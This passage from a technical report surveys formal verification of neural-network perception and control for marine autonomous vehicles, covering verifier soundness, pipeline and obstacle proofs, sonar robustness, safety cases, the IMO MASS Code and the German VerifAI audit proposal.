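There appear to be no other awards under the Navy's topic and no independent measurements of TOOL-VAN or optoXense's first-phase tool.

### Can engineers use these tools?

Charles River Analytics says it studied how Defense Department analysts and ordinary users would work with TOOL-VAN, and used the findings in the design. It does not report the number of participants or the results. Apparently, no published study has tested whether engineers without training in verification can use any of these toolboxes correctly. Such a study could give participants the haze job and measure how many write the correct requirement and how many understand what "unknown" means.

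Bukhari and colleagues checked the LEGO-road robot with NNV and got ranges too wide to interpret. If the tool had also displayed the range found by testing, they could have seen how much of the width came from real variation.

MathWorks' worked example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows some of the manual work that remains. The final check takes one line of code, but first the user sets 17 solver options, such as how many cases the solver processes at once and how it chooses where to split. MathWorks copied the values by hand from the settings that alpha-beta-CROWN's developers had used in an earlier competition, but an engineer with a new network, such as the haze controller, has no such settings to copy. MathWorks also had to change one value from "max" to "min", because its version of the network gives the best advisory the highest score and the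 competition's version gives it the lowest. The user also has to rescale the network's weights and inputs to match the competition's version.

Competition results depend on similar tuning. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that NNV's team used the same approach on every benchmark that year. By 2026, the team was tailoring its approach to each benchmark. The organisers have suggested reducing tuning in future competitions, and two researchers at RWTH Aachen University have worked on configuring alpha-beta-CROWN automatically.

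Two other entries suggest what an engineer could expect without expert tuning. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no such tuning, settled 78% of the main-track queries, compared with 94% for alpha-beta-CROWN. SuperSimple, which its developer intended partly as a guide to what non-experts can achieve, settled 46%. The work is harder than these figures suggest, because the competition supplied every query ready-made.

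### Checking the verifier

Engineers who don't see the details of a toolbox can't easily spot its mistakes. According to its release notes, NNV has 833 automated tests, all of which pass. The tests run 48.6% of the code overall and almost 90% of the parts that handle networks and sets. Such tests catch many programming errors but can't prove that the tool is sound.

One source of error is rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 from the result gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. A graphics processor and a boat's computer may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different commands on each. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding only when it runs on an ordinary processor, according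 to its developers. With other tools, an engineer can leave a margin by proving y ≥ 0.001 instead of y ≥ 0, provided the total rounding error is known to be smaller than 0.001.

Rounding has also caused disputes about counterexamples. Suppose a requirement covers distances up to 0.18 at the network's input, and a tool returns a counterexample at 0.180001. Under the competition's earlier rules, the counterexample could count as correct if it fell within the permitted tolerance, even though another tool had correctly proved the requirement up to 0.18. Since 2026, the organisers have required the input to lie exactly within its limits. They then run the network on that input in a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge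 that this run also involves rounding, so cases very close to the boundary may still depend on the software.

Tools can also interpret the same file differently. The rudder query specifies a command with y < 0. A tool that read this as y ≤ 0 would report a counterexample when the network holds the rudder amidships, even though the requirement allows this. At the time of the competition, one entry, Agate, couldn't handle strict inequalities. VNN-LIB 2.0 settles such details, and every benchmark in the main track provided its queries in this version. Some tools still fell back on the old version for expressions they didn't recognise.

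A correct proof may apply to a different network from the one on the boat. MathWorks' example verifies a rescaled copy of the original network. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rescaling rounds every weight again, and the solver would not detect a mistake in the conversion code. Engineers change the weights more when they store them in fewer bits to run a network on a small computer. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so rounding moves each weight by up to half a step, or about 0.2% of the range of weights in its layer.

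NNV 3.0 can include such weight changes in a proof. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by letting every weight in one layer vary by up to 0.2% of the range. They proved that the label stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13. They changed only one layer at a time, but compressing a network usually changes all of them. The method also doesn't model fixed-point arithmetic, the simplified calculations that small computers often use with such weights. An engineer who already has the compressed network should verify it directly and then compare its outputs with those of the boat's computer.

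*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Its developers trained the networks to give wrong answers at those inputs and correct answers at most others. An engineer could plant a counterexample in the haze controller by adding a narrow spike that makes it turn to port only near t = 0.501. If the toolbox still proves the requirement, its other proofs cannot be trusted either.

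ACT, another competition tool, compares the bounds it computes with values from sample runs. If it bounds a unit's value between 0 and 2 but a sample run gives 2.1, one of the calculations must be wrong. This check takes little computation, and any toolbox could include it. But it finds only errors that the samples expose, and ACT still received penalties.

A proof certificate gives much stronger assurance, and research on producing such certificates is growing. The verifier writes down its reasoning in enough detail for a separate, simpler program to check it. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1, a certificate for y < 2.5 could list three cases:

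1. If x₁ + x₂ < 0, the first unit is off. The second is at most 2, because x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2.
2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0, then y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
3. If both sums are at least 0, then y = 2x₁. Doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each inequality follows. It can be a short program because it doesn't have to find the cases or choose the multipliers, which is the difficult part. It can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own. Running the network on the given input is enough to check a counterexample.

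Certificates for large networks may be very long, because a proof that splits the problem into a million cases needs an entry for each. A certificate also can't show that the toolbox imported the right network, that the boat's computer rounds the same way, or that the haze formula is realistic.

### Language models as assistants

An engineer who finds the query language difficult could ask a language model to write the requirement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda in which models draft requirements and tests from regulations, accident reports and design documents, and other software checks the drafts. The models would write in a restricted language designed for this purpose, because it is easier to check than ordinary simulator code.

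For road vehicles, TARGET translates traffic regulations into a restricted language, checks the result and builds simulated scenarios from it. SAFE does the same with accident reports, including sketches of the road. A maritime version could start from the COLREGs and collision investigations.

Automatic checks can show that a draft has valid syntax, uses consistent units and doesn't contradict itself, but not always that it means what the engineer intended. Suppose a model drafts the rudder requirement for vessels on the port bow instead of the starboard bow. The draft passes all three checks, and a verifier may even prove it, but the requirement the engineer intended remains unproved. Testing the draft on recorded encounters that a mariner has already judged would probably reveal the mistake. Zheng and colleagues also recommend recording each draft's source, its assumptions and the checks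 it has passed.

A language model could also choose the solver and its settings, which is less risky. If it picks a slow method for the haze job, the engineer loses time, but a proof from a sound solver remains valid. The toolbox would still have to prevent the model from choosing a statistical method and presenting the result as a proof.

Language models can write the verifier itself, as Anthropic's Claude did for Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck received no penalties there, but that doesn't prove it is sound. If it produced certificates and an independent program checked them, engineers could rely on its proofs without trusting its code.

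## Applying the methods to marine vehicles

A closed-loop proof requires equations of motion, and a boat's equations contain more unknowns than a car's. The water itself moves, its drag on the hull changes with speed, and waves both push the hull and tilt the camera. Researchers have still proved some properties of underwater vehicles with neural controllers, mostly for models fitted to a simulator.

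### A simple model of a surface vessel

*Survey of Deep Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Marine Environments* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) lists six ways a vessel moves. Surge (forwards), sway (sideways) and yaw (turning) determine where it goes. Heave (up and down), pitch and roll mostly affect what its sensors record, and the usual steering model omits them.

Let x and y be the position to the north and east, ψ the heading, u and v the forward and sideways speeds through the water, and r the rate of turn. The position then changes by

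ẋ = u cos ψ − v sin ψ + c₁

ẏ = u sin ψ + v cos ψ + c₂

ψ̇ = r

where c₁ and c₂ are the speeds of the current. The forces change the speeds:

m₁u̇ = m₂vr − d₁u + T + w₁

m₂v̇ = −m₁ur − d₂v + w₂

m₃ṙ = (m₁ − m₂)uv − d₃r + R + w₃

T is the engine's thrust, R is the turning effect of the rudder, the d terms are drag, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the effects of wind and waves. Both m₁ and m₂ are larger than the boat's own mass because the hull also accelerates some of the surrounding water. This added mass is greater for sideways motion, so m₂ exceeds m₁.

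The equation for sway, or sideways motion, contains no command. Qiao and colleagues note that most existing surface vehicles are underactuated, meaning they can't control every motion directly. A boat that can't push itself sideways has to point into a side current to stay on its track. If it moves at 2 metres per second through the water and the current is 0.5 metres per second, the angle is 14 degrees. A buoy straight ahead on the track then appears 14 degrees to one side in the image, so the current changes the images even when the light and weather stay the same.

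Wind force grows with the square of wind speed. A wind of 10 metres per second on 2 square metres of hull and cabin pushes with roughly 120 newtons, and doubling the wind speed raises the force to roughly 480 newtons. Waves produce a force that swings back and forth every few seconds, plus a much smaller steady push.

To estimate the limits of these terms, an engineer needs recordings from real voyages:

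1. Record the commands, position, heading, wind and speed through the water.
2. Subtract the velocity through the water from the satellite-measured velocity. If the boat moves north at 2 metres per second through the water but also drifts east at 0.3 over the ground, the current is 0.3 metres per second to the east.
3. Compare the measured acceleration with the model's prediction. If the boat accelerates sideways by 0.06 metres per second squared more than predicted and m₂ is 500 kilograms, the unexplained force is 30 newtons.
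4. Average this force over several minutes to find its steady part. What remains is mainly due to waves and gusts.
5. Take the largest value from each voyage and compute a conformal bound, which for 19 voyages and a 5% failure rate is the largest of the 19.

Like the bounds on perception errors, these limits hold only in similar weather and with the same controller. If a new controller turns the boat side-on to the waves, the boat will meet larger sideways forces than any in the old recordings. The recordings should therefore include every heading relative to the waves.

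### Assumptions that fail at sea

Waves break the assumption that errors in the image and forces on the hull are independent, because the same wave pushes the hull and tilts the camera. Suppose the camera is 2 metres above the water and the software calculates the buoy's distance from its angle below the horizontal, which is 1.9 degrees at 60 metres. If the software doesn't correct for the tilt, it will estimate 126 metres when a wave tips the bow down by 1 degree and 39 metres when the bow tips up by 1 degree.

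Separate worst-case limits remain sound here, but they can be loose. In the cross-track example with a camera, an estimation error of up to 0.5 metres and a push of up to 0.2 metres per step kept the boat within 0.9 metres of the track. If every push to the right comes with an error that makes the boat steer left, the two nearly cancel, and the true limit could be as low as 0.1 metres. A probability calculation that assumes independence can underestimate the risk. If a large push and a large error each occur in 1% of steps, independence implies that they occur together once in 10,000 steps, but when the same waves cause both, it could be once in 100. The remedy is to add pitch and roll to the state and compute both the image and the motion from them. An inertial sensor can also correct much of the tilt, which leaves a smaller error to bound.

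The assumption that disturbances average out fails for currents. An uncorrected boat pushed 0.1 metres left or right at random every half second typically ends up about 2.4 metres off its track after five minutes, compared with 60 metres if every push is in the same direction. A worst-case limit includes the constant push, but a model that draws a new random push at each step gives it almost no probability. An engineer can instead treat the current as an unknown constant within a stated range, or estimate it during the mission, as Mahesh and colleagues did with the disturbances on their small catamaran.

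A marine vehicle's added mass and drag are uncertain, which violates the assumption that the coefficients in its equations are known. *A neural network based controller for underwater robotic vehicles* (2022) simulates depth control with a drag coefficient of 250 N/(m/s)² and allows for errors of up to 10% in the model's parameters. With a steady thrust of 250 newtons, the vehicle would travel 60 metres in a minute at the nominal drag, and between 57 and 63 metres if the drag coefficient is off by up to 10%. Reachability tools can treat such a coefficient as another constant with a range of possible values, which adds one state variable.

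The vehicle also loses satellite positioning under water, so the controller no longer receives a position close to the true one. A speed error of only 2 centimetres per second adds up to 72 metres in an hour. According to the review *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026), even minor early deviations may accumulate into significant drift on long missions. Acoustic beacons limit the drift within their range. Another remedy is to state the requirement relative to something the vehicle can sense, such as its distance from a pipeline, instead of a position on a map.

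Finally, statistical bounds assume that the recordings resemble the mission's conditions, but few labeled images come from storms. Few public sonar datasets have labels either, and experts can take many months to interpret a survey, according to *Machine Learning for Shipwreck Segmentation from Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (2024). Synthetic images can help with training, but the bound should be computed from real ones. If the engineer has recordings only from moderate seas, the guarantee should be limited to those conditions.

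### Following a pipeline

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded much of the work on underwater vehicles through its Assured Autonomy programme. One of the programme's challenge problems involved a vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed and inspects it for cracks.

The group at the University of Pennsylvania that worked on this problem had earlier built the closed-loop tool Verisig, which the Navy's request names. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, turned the network into equations of motion so that existing reachability tools could analyse it together with the plant. Their networks use the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in place of the ReLU. If a quantity g starts at ½ and follows

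ġ = z·g(1 − g)

for one unit of time, it ends at exactly σ(z). The tool can therefore compute each layer by letting an imaginary clock run from 0 to 1 while the vehicle stands still.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes the pipeline follower. Its model has eight states, including two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The other four have no direct physical meaning and came from fitting linear equations to the vehicle's behaviour. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning receives the heading and the range to the pipe, and chooses a new command every two seconds. The vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds so that its side-looking sonar can cover the pipe. Those 30 seconds contain 15 control cycles, compared with 150 for the boat that steers five times a second.

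The proof succeeded for a certain set of distances and headings. It assumes that the vehicle moves as the model predicts and that the heading error, which grows during turns, stays within a stated range. The researchers built one monitor to estimate the probability that the vehicle is in the verified set and another to check whether the last four observations fit the model. Multiplying the two results gives an overall confidence. For example, results of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

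The monitors were tested in 194 runs of a detailed simulator. The vehicle started 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, heading towards it, and had to make a sharp turn. In about a third of the runs, a fin got stuck and limited the turn. When the assumptions did not hold, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were not needlessly strict.

The monitors were useful but imperfect. On the usual scale for such warnings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of safe above unsafe moments, the product scored 0.82 and the first monitor alone scored 0.80. A method that learned from both monitors' joint results reached 0.92. In its worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points. Cautious tuning removed this overconfidence but raised the average error from 11 to 31 percentage points. The paper suggests using such monitors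 as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

Multiplying confidences also requires the assumptions to fail independently. A strong current could both push the vehicle out of the verified set and make its motion differ from the model.

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) compares several trained controllers for a pipeline-tracking vehicle by their risk in a modelled environment. This comparison helps an engineer choose between controllers in a way that a verdict of "proved" or "unknown" does not.

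### Avoiding an obstacle, and docking

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues at Vanderbilt University checked whether an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline avoids a box in its path (*Case Study: Safety Verification of an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle*, 2020). The vehicle is 2 metres long, travels at about 1.5 metres per second and must stay more than 2 metres from the centre of the box. Its neural controller has two layers of 32 ReLU units. The controller's inputs are the distance to the box and the closest distance at which the vehicle would pass it.

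The full simulated system was too complicated to analyse, so the researchers simplified everything around the controller:

- They replaced the forward-looking sonar with a network of seven layers of 10 units, which computes the controller's two inputs from the positions of the vehicle and the box.
- They replaced the code that converts the controller's output into a heading change and a speed with a network of 50 units.
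- They replaced the nonlinear vehicle and its low-level control code with eight-state linear equations, which they fitted to recorded manoeuvres from the simulator.

The tool computed exact star sets for the three networks. After each one-second step, it merged the possible states into a single box. In three of the four scenarios, it proved that the vehicle passed safely over periods of 24 to 30 seconds. In the fourth, the vehicle started 17 metres from the obstacle, heading towards it. The reachable set touched the unsafe area after 11 seconds, which left the result inconclusive.

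These results only weakly support the conclusion of Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues that their method scales to real-world applications. The starting sets allowed each state to vary by only 0.0001 either way, so each proof covers little more than a single run. The states also have no direct physical meaning, so it is hard to enlarge the set to cover, say, half a metre of uncertainty in position. In a validation run, the linear model's position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 metres on average. The proof doesn't add this error to the reachable set, although the error is nearly a third of the required 2 metres. The equations also contain no separate term for an ocean current.

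A more complete proof is possible when the controller is ordinary code with no neural network. *Case Study: Verifying Safety of a UUV Heading PID Controller* extends theorems about one such controller, which controls an underwater vehicle's heading, down to its source code.

The Vanderbilt group also monitored vehicles during operation. In the slides *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, Johnson (2024) shows the architecture of a representative vehicle, the BlueROV, a small and fairly cheap underwater robot, and demonstrates the monitor in simulation. The monitor ignores the networks and repeatedly computes where the vehicle could go next, once for normal operation and once for degraded control, such as after a thruster failure. A related demonstration keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area and allows for 0.025% uncertainty in position, speed and heading.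 At 1.5 metres per second, the allowed speed error is less than half a millimetre per second, far smaller than one would expect without satellite positioning.

Verified neural controllers are rarely tested in water. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) studied a BlueROV2 that learned to dock in a cage without collisions. The researchers used reachability analysis first to examine small regions of states and then to assess overall reliability. They worked in a simulator and in a real tank, where they demonstrated both safe and unsafe cases. The tank tests used a real hull and real thrusters, but a tank has no waves, tide or murky water.

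More recent trials have tested learned controllers in harbours but have not added proofs about their behaviour. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) reports tests of a learned obstacle-avoidance controller on a BlueROV2 Heavy in a harbour in Marseille. The obstacles were simulated to protect the robot, and an acoustic system gave its position to within a metre. The trials therefore did not test the detection of real obstacles.

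For learned surface navigation, *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) gives an example of a property similar to the rudder rule. The network takes seven inputs and scores three actions. For a range of inputs that describes a position close to the coast, moving left must never score highest. Proving this property would rule out one bad command near the coast, but the vehicle could still drift ashore.

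### Treating sonar as an image

A sidescan sonar builds an image one line per pulse as the vehicle moves. Johnson describes sonar data as images that the vehicle acquires slowly, so image networks and their verifiers can process them.

Johnson's group worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman on a network that marks pipes in sonar images. It uses the SegNet design, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again to label every pixel. The input has 100 by 512 pixels, so the network assigns 51,200 labels. The researchers trained it on synthetic sonar images and analysed it on real ones. Johnson says they proved that there were no harmful changes up to a certain size across the test set, but that he has to be "a little vague". His slides don't give that size, the number of images or the share of pixels with guaranteed labels.

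His examples with public data show how such a proof works and how small the changes can be. The researchers multiply a noise pattern by an unknown number α and add it to the image. They then pass the resulting set of images through the network as an ImageStar and count the pixels whose label can't change. This took about 20 seconds for a 21-layer network and an image of 28 by 56 pixels with four altered pixels. The sonar image has about 33 times as many pixels. In the slides, α is at most 0.00000002 for the large classifier VGG16.

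The limits on size may explain why other researchers are more pessimistic. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) states that existing deterministic techniques don't scale to segmentation models and proposes probabilistic guarantees instead. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. A proof for a very small change on a large network is consistent with both statements, but nobody can tell how useful Johnson's result is without knowing the size of the change.

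Pixel changes are also a poor model of some sonar errors. If the vehicle yaws by 5 degrees between two pulses, the beam hits the seabed 2.6 metres further along at a range of 30 metres, which makes a straight pipe look bent in the image. *ROSAR* tests random noise and a more realistic fault, dark horizontal lines across the image.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Robust Sonar Perception*, made the problem smaller by cutting the image into tiles. A small network detects whether each tile contains part of the pipeline, and ordinary code calculates the range from the positive tiles. The verifier Neurify checks whether a limited change to the pixels could alter each tile's label. If the check is inconclusive, the method treats the label as one that could change. It then calculates the range for every combination of values that the uncertain labels could take, so ten uncertain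 tiles give 1,024 combinations.

The result is an error in metres, which a closed-loop analysis can use directly. At the largest reported limit on pixel changes, the average range error was 17.9%, or about 4.7 metres at the average range of 26.2 metres. All the sonar images came from a simulator, with artificial noise.

The pipeline-following proof from the same university assumes that the range measurement is exact. At 12 metres from the pipe, an error of 17.9% would be 2.1 metres, slightly more than the distance to the 10-metre limit. The obvious next step is to add the sonar error to the closed-loop model, though this would probably shrink the set of safe starting positions. Such a proof would need the largest error, not the average. The 2-centimetre range error that *Low-Cost Underwater In-Pipe Centering and Inspection Using a Minimal-Sensing Robot* (2026) reports for a BlueROV2's sonar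 in a swimming pool is also a typical error, not the largest. People labelled the 1,000 sonar profiles by eye, so the figure measures how well the software interprets the sonar data rather than how accurate the sonar is.

### How much of a vessel the proofs cover

A full marine system contains at least a detector, a tracker that combines detections over time, a planner that chooses the route, and a controller. The table shows which parts each study analysed together.

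| Study | Analysed together | Left out | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline following | Controller, vehicle, bounded heading error | Sonar images, range error | Simulated |
| Obstacle avoidance | Substitute for the sonar, controller, output conversion, vehicle | Sonar images, error of the vehicle model | Simulated |
| Sonar tiles | Tile classifier, range calculation | Controller, vehicle | Simulated |
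| Sonar segmentation | Segmentation network | Everything that uses the labels | Real sonar |

None of these studies includes a tracker. A tracker assigns each detection to a vessel, and a wrong assignment can swap the identities of two boats that pass close to each other. Each possible assignment is a separate case to verify, and the tracker carries each assignment forward, so the number of cases multiplies over time. A proof that the detector finds both boats in every image doesn't rule out a swap.

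The planner is a particularly important gap for surface vessels. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which COLREGs violations were the largest contributing factor. Krasowski and Althoff's guarantee for a learned planner covers some of these rules, but only for two power-driven vessels on the open sea, and it assumes the other vessel's position is known. With more vessels, the number of combinations grows, and each vessel may react to the others.

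The haze and search-and-rescue studies described earlier cover only perception, and the Charles River experiments used no deep network. Combining these results would require the guarantee from each proof to match the assumptions of the next, for the same vehicle and weather.

### The Navy's three use cases

The undersea search is the closest match. The sonar studies cover one part of it, finding a pipe, under limited pixel changes. They don't address seabed type, object orientation or combining sonar with a camera. The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) says that verification tools mainly handle classification and are limited for detection, segmentation and mapping. Robustness also doesn't show that the network finds the objects.

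Docking is the closest marine counterpart to aerial refuelling, because in both the vehicle has to approach a target and make contact safely. However, a docking cage in a tank stays still, while a refuelling basket swings behind the tanker. The keypoint proofs for aircraft cover the perception side of such a task, but only for very small image changes. No study described here combines them with a proof of the approach itself.

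The methods offer the least support for coastal mapping without satellite positioning. The property of not turning towards the coast covers only single commands, and the monitor for a permitted area assumes a much more accurate position than such a vehicle would have. In its text on HigherGov, the Navy also asks for the map within a specific time window. The pipeline and obstacle proofs show that a vehicle stays out of danger for up to 30 seconds, which could be true of a vehicle that never finishes its survey. Proving that it finishes on time would require finding states from which it is certain to reach the goal despite the current, over a mission that may last hours.

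## Using verification results to approve autonomous vessels

The proofs for marine vehicles each cover part of a vessel, but whoever approves a vessel has to judge all of it. A safety case is a written argument that connects the proofs to that judgment. It divides a claim about the whole vessel into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A proof typically supports one of the smaller claims, and every assumption behind the proof becomes another claim that needs its own evidence.

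### One claim and its evidence

Suppose a company wants approval for an uncrewed vessel with a top speed of 8 metres per second, and claims in its safety case that "the vessel keeps clear of small craft in moderate haze". The company first has to define these terms. Small craft are boats that move at up to 5 metres per second, and "keeps clear" means stopping at least 50 metres away. Moderate haze means daylight with a visibility of at least 1 kilometre, where visibility is the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through. In these conditions, at least 55% of the light from an object 200 metres away reaches the camera.

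As in the buoy example, the company can now use the vessel's stopping distance to calculate how far away the detector must report a craft. The vessel takes 2 seconds to respond and then slows down by 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 10 seconds and 48 metres to stop. A craft coming straight at it covers 50 metres in that time. To leave 50 metres between them, the vessel has to begin the stop by the time the craft is 148 metres away. If the detector reports the craft at 200 metres, the two close the remaining 52 metres in 4 seconds, so the vessel has 4 seconds to begin the stop.

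The company photographs 200 small craft in clear air from 150 to 200 metres away. For each photograph, a verifier proves that the detector's confidence stays above 0.70 under any simulated haze that lets through between 55% and 100% of the light. The detector reports a craft whenever its confidence exceeds 0.50. If the company chose the 200 craft at random from those it expects to meet, it can claim with 95% confidence that the proof would succeed for at least 98.5% of all such craft.

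The proof covers only haze computed by a formula, so the company also tests how the detector performs in real haze. It photographs 99 other craft at their moorings, once in clear air and once in haze. It then applies the formula to each clear photograph and runs the detector on both hazy versions. In 95 of the 99 pairs, the detector's confidence is at most 0.15 lower in real haze than in computed haze. By conformal prediction, the same limit holds for the next craft with 95% probability. The confidence in real haze is then at least 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, which is enough for the detector to report the craft. If the limit had been 0.25, the proof would still be correct but would no longer support the claim.

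Together, the two risks mean that the detector may miss about 6.5% of craft in a single image. If it misses a grey boat in haze once, it will probably miss it again in the next 20 images, which the camera records in the 4 seconds to spare. The company therefore runs the complete software in 3,000 simulated encounters, drawn at random from the operating conditions. If the vessel keeps clear in all of them, the company can be 95% confident that it would fail to do so in fewer than 0.1% of such simulated encounters.

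After 59 successful encounters in a sea trial, the company can claim only that fewer than 5% of encounters fail. But the trial includes the real hull, the tracker and sea spray, and it tests the figures used in the calculation. For example, if it shows that the loaded vessel decelerates at only 0.8 m/s², the vessel has to start stopping at 166 metres, and the time to spare drops from 4 seconds to 2.6.

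| Evidence | Assumption | How to check the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier result | The verifier analysed the network installed on the vessel | Compare the files, and the outputs on the vessel's own computer |
| Surrogate-error measurement | Haze in service resembles haze at the moorings | Repeat the measurement in other places and seasons |
| Simulation campaign | Simulated misses last as long as real ones | Compare with recordings from the camera |
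| Sea trial | Other crews behave like the crews in the trial | Record encounters during early operation |

The claim as a whole also depends on the assumptions that the vessel will detect when visibility falls below 1 kilometre and that the crew of the small craft will not keep heading for a vessel that has stopped.

The proof adds only modestly to this argument. It rules out failure at untested haze densities, but Paterson and colleagues found the same haze limits for their traffic-sign classifiers by simple testing. The final claim is also statistical, because it depends on the three other kinds of evidence. If the company retrains the detector, it has to redo the proof, the surrogate-error measurement and at least part of the simulations and trials, but the measured stopping distance remains valid.

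### The MASS Code

The government whose flag a ship flies usually approves it, often through a classification society, a private organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. These governments had no common rules for autonomous ships until May 2026, when the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). The IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not cover the Navy's vehicles.

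The IMO plans to develop a mandatory version of the Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026). Before that, governments are to gather experience with the voluntary Code, but the Maritime Safety Committee, which adopted it, has yet to decide how they will do this. The committee is due to re-establish a working group on this experience-gathering phase at its next session, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*.

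The MASS Code sets goals and leaves the technical solution to the designer. Under the Code, the company lists who or what performs each function in each part of the voyage, people or software, and who supervises it. A safety case for collision avoidance can follow the same division. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) describes the Code as covering four degrees of autonomy, but the adopted text contains no such scale.

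The company and the flag government work through five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing and other verification, final approval, and operation. Before testing begins, the company submits a plan for verifying the autonomous functions. The plan should consider high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states, among other things. The IMO recommends model tests or simulations before the full-scale test, but simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". A company may use other verification methods if the government approves its request.

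**Risk assessment.** The ship should be as safe as a conventional one. The company should analyse single failures and also foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, such as haze, which degrades the images from every camera on board. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is higher. The company also has to verify that each protective measure works. A shield or a fallback controller could count as a layer, and a proof could support the claim that it works.

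**Operating conditions.** Each autonomous system needs defined operating limits, such as maximum wind speed and wave height, and should be able to detect whether conditions are still within them. If conditions fall outside one system's limits, the ship may continue as long as it stays within the limits set for the whole ship. Otherwise, it should enter a predefined fallback state. In the haze example, the vessel would need to measure visibility reliably and respond safely when it drops below 1 kilometre.

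Developers should test software throughout its life, keep it auditable and make it "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes. People responsible for the ship should be able to check and override the software. A proof that a network never commands a turn to port in some situation could support the requirement that software behave consistently in a variety of circumstances, but it doesn't explain why the network chooses the commands it does. Replacing or updating software in a way that may affect its stability can lead to an additional survey. The government would decide whether retraining a network counts as such an update.

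The Code mentions neither machine learning nor artificial intelligence, although IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) calls it a code for "AI-enabled" ships. The Code also doesn't mention formal proof, and it defines verification as "testing and evaluation". A company can therefore offer a proof as one of the other verification methods, but it has to persuade a government that may have no one able to judge the proof.

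### The German VerifAI study

Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency and the Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics and Services had already examined how an authority could audit such software. Their study is called VerifAI, like the unrelated Berkeley toolkit. Stach, Koch and colleagues summarised its results in *VerifAI* in September 2024.

Stach and colleagues found 18 AI-based products for autonomous ships that were on the market or close to it. All 18 relied on ordinary colour cameras. Radar and the system ships use to broadcast their positions follow standards for exchanging data, but ship cameras have no such standard, so auditing each product takes extra effort. The European Union's directive on marine equipment lists standards for particular types of equipment and does not cover these products. Stach and colleagues conclude that the products' safety therefore depends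 on the manufacturers, who are reluctant to disclose how the products work.

The researchers propose a new part of the directive's approval procedure, called Module K. It gives manufacturers a guideline for making a product auditable and gives the authority a guideline for the audit itself:

1. **Preliminary audit.** The authority confirms that the product contains AI and that the manufacturer has divided it into components. For each component, it checks the description of inputs and outputs, the operating conditions, and the measures and thresholds for success.
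2. **Main audit.** The authority checks that the product complies with existing regulations. It then obtains test data that the manufacturer did not use in development, runs the components on them and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It also decides which events will require a new audit, such as a software update.
3. **Re-audit.** After such an event, or at a set interval, the authority repeats the audit. It may limit this to the components that have changed.

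The audit is meant to establish whether a component works without examining how. This lets an authority test any kind of network without understanding its internal structure or seeing its weights. The researchers suggest generating synthetic images for the tests, partly because the manufacturer can't have trained the network on them. Synthetic images bring back the surrogate problem, however, since a detector may pass in synthetic haze and fail in real haze.

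Auditing each component separately is also risky, because a vessel can be unsafe even when its detector is accurate, as in the buoy example. For the same reason, auditing only a changed detector could miss a failure in the closed loop. An authority would need to add a requirement for the whole vessel and derive the component thresholds from it.

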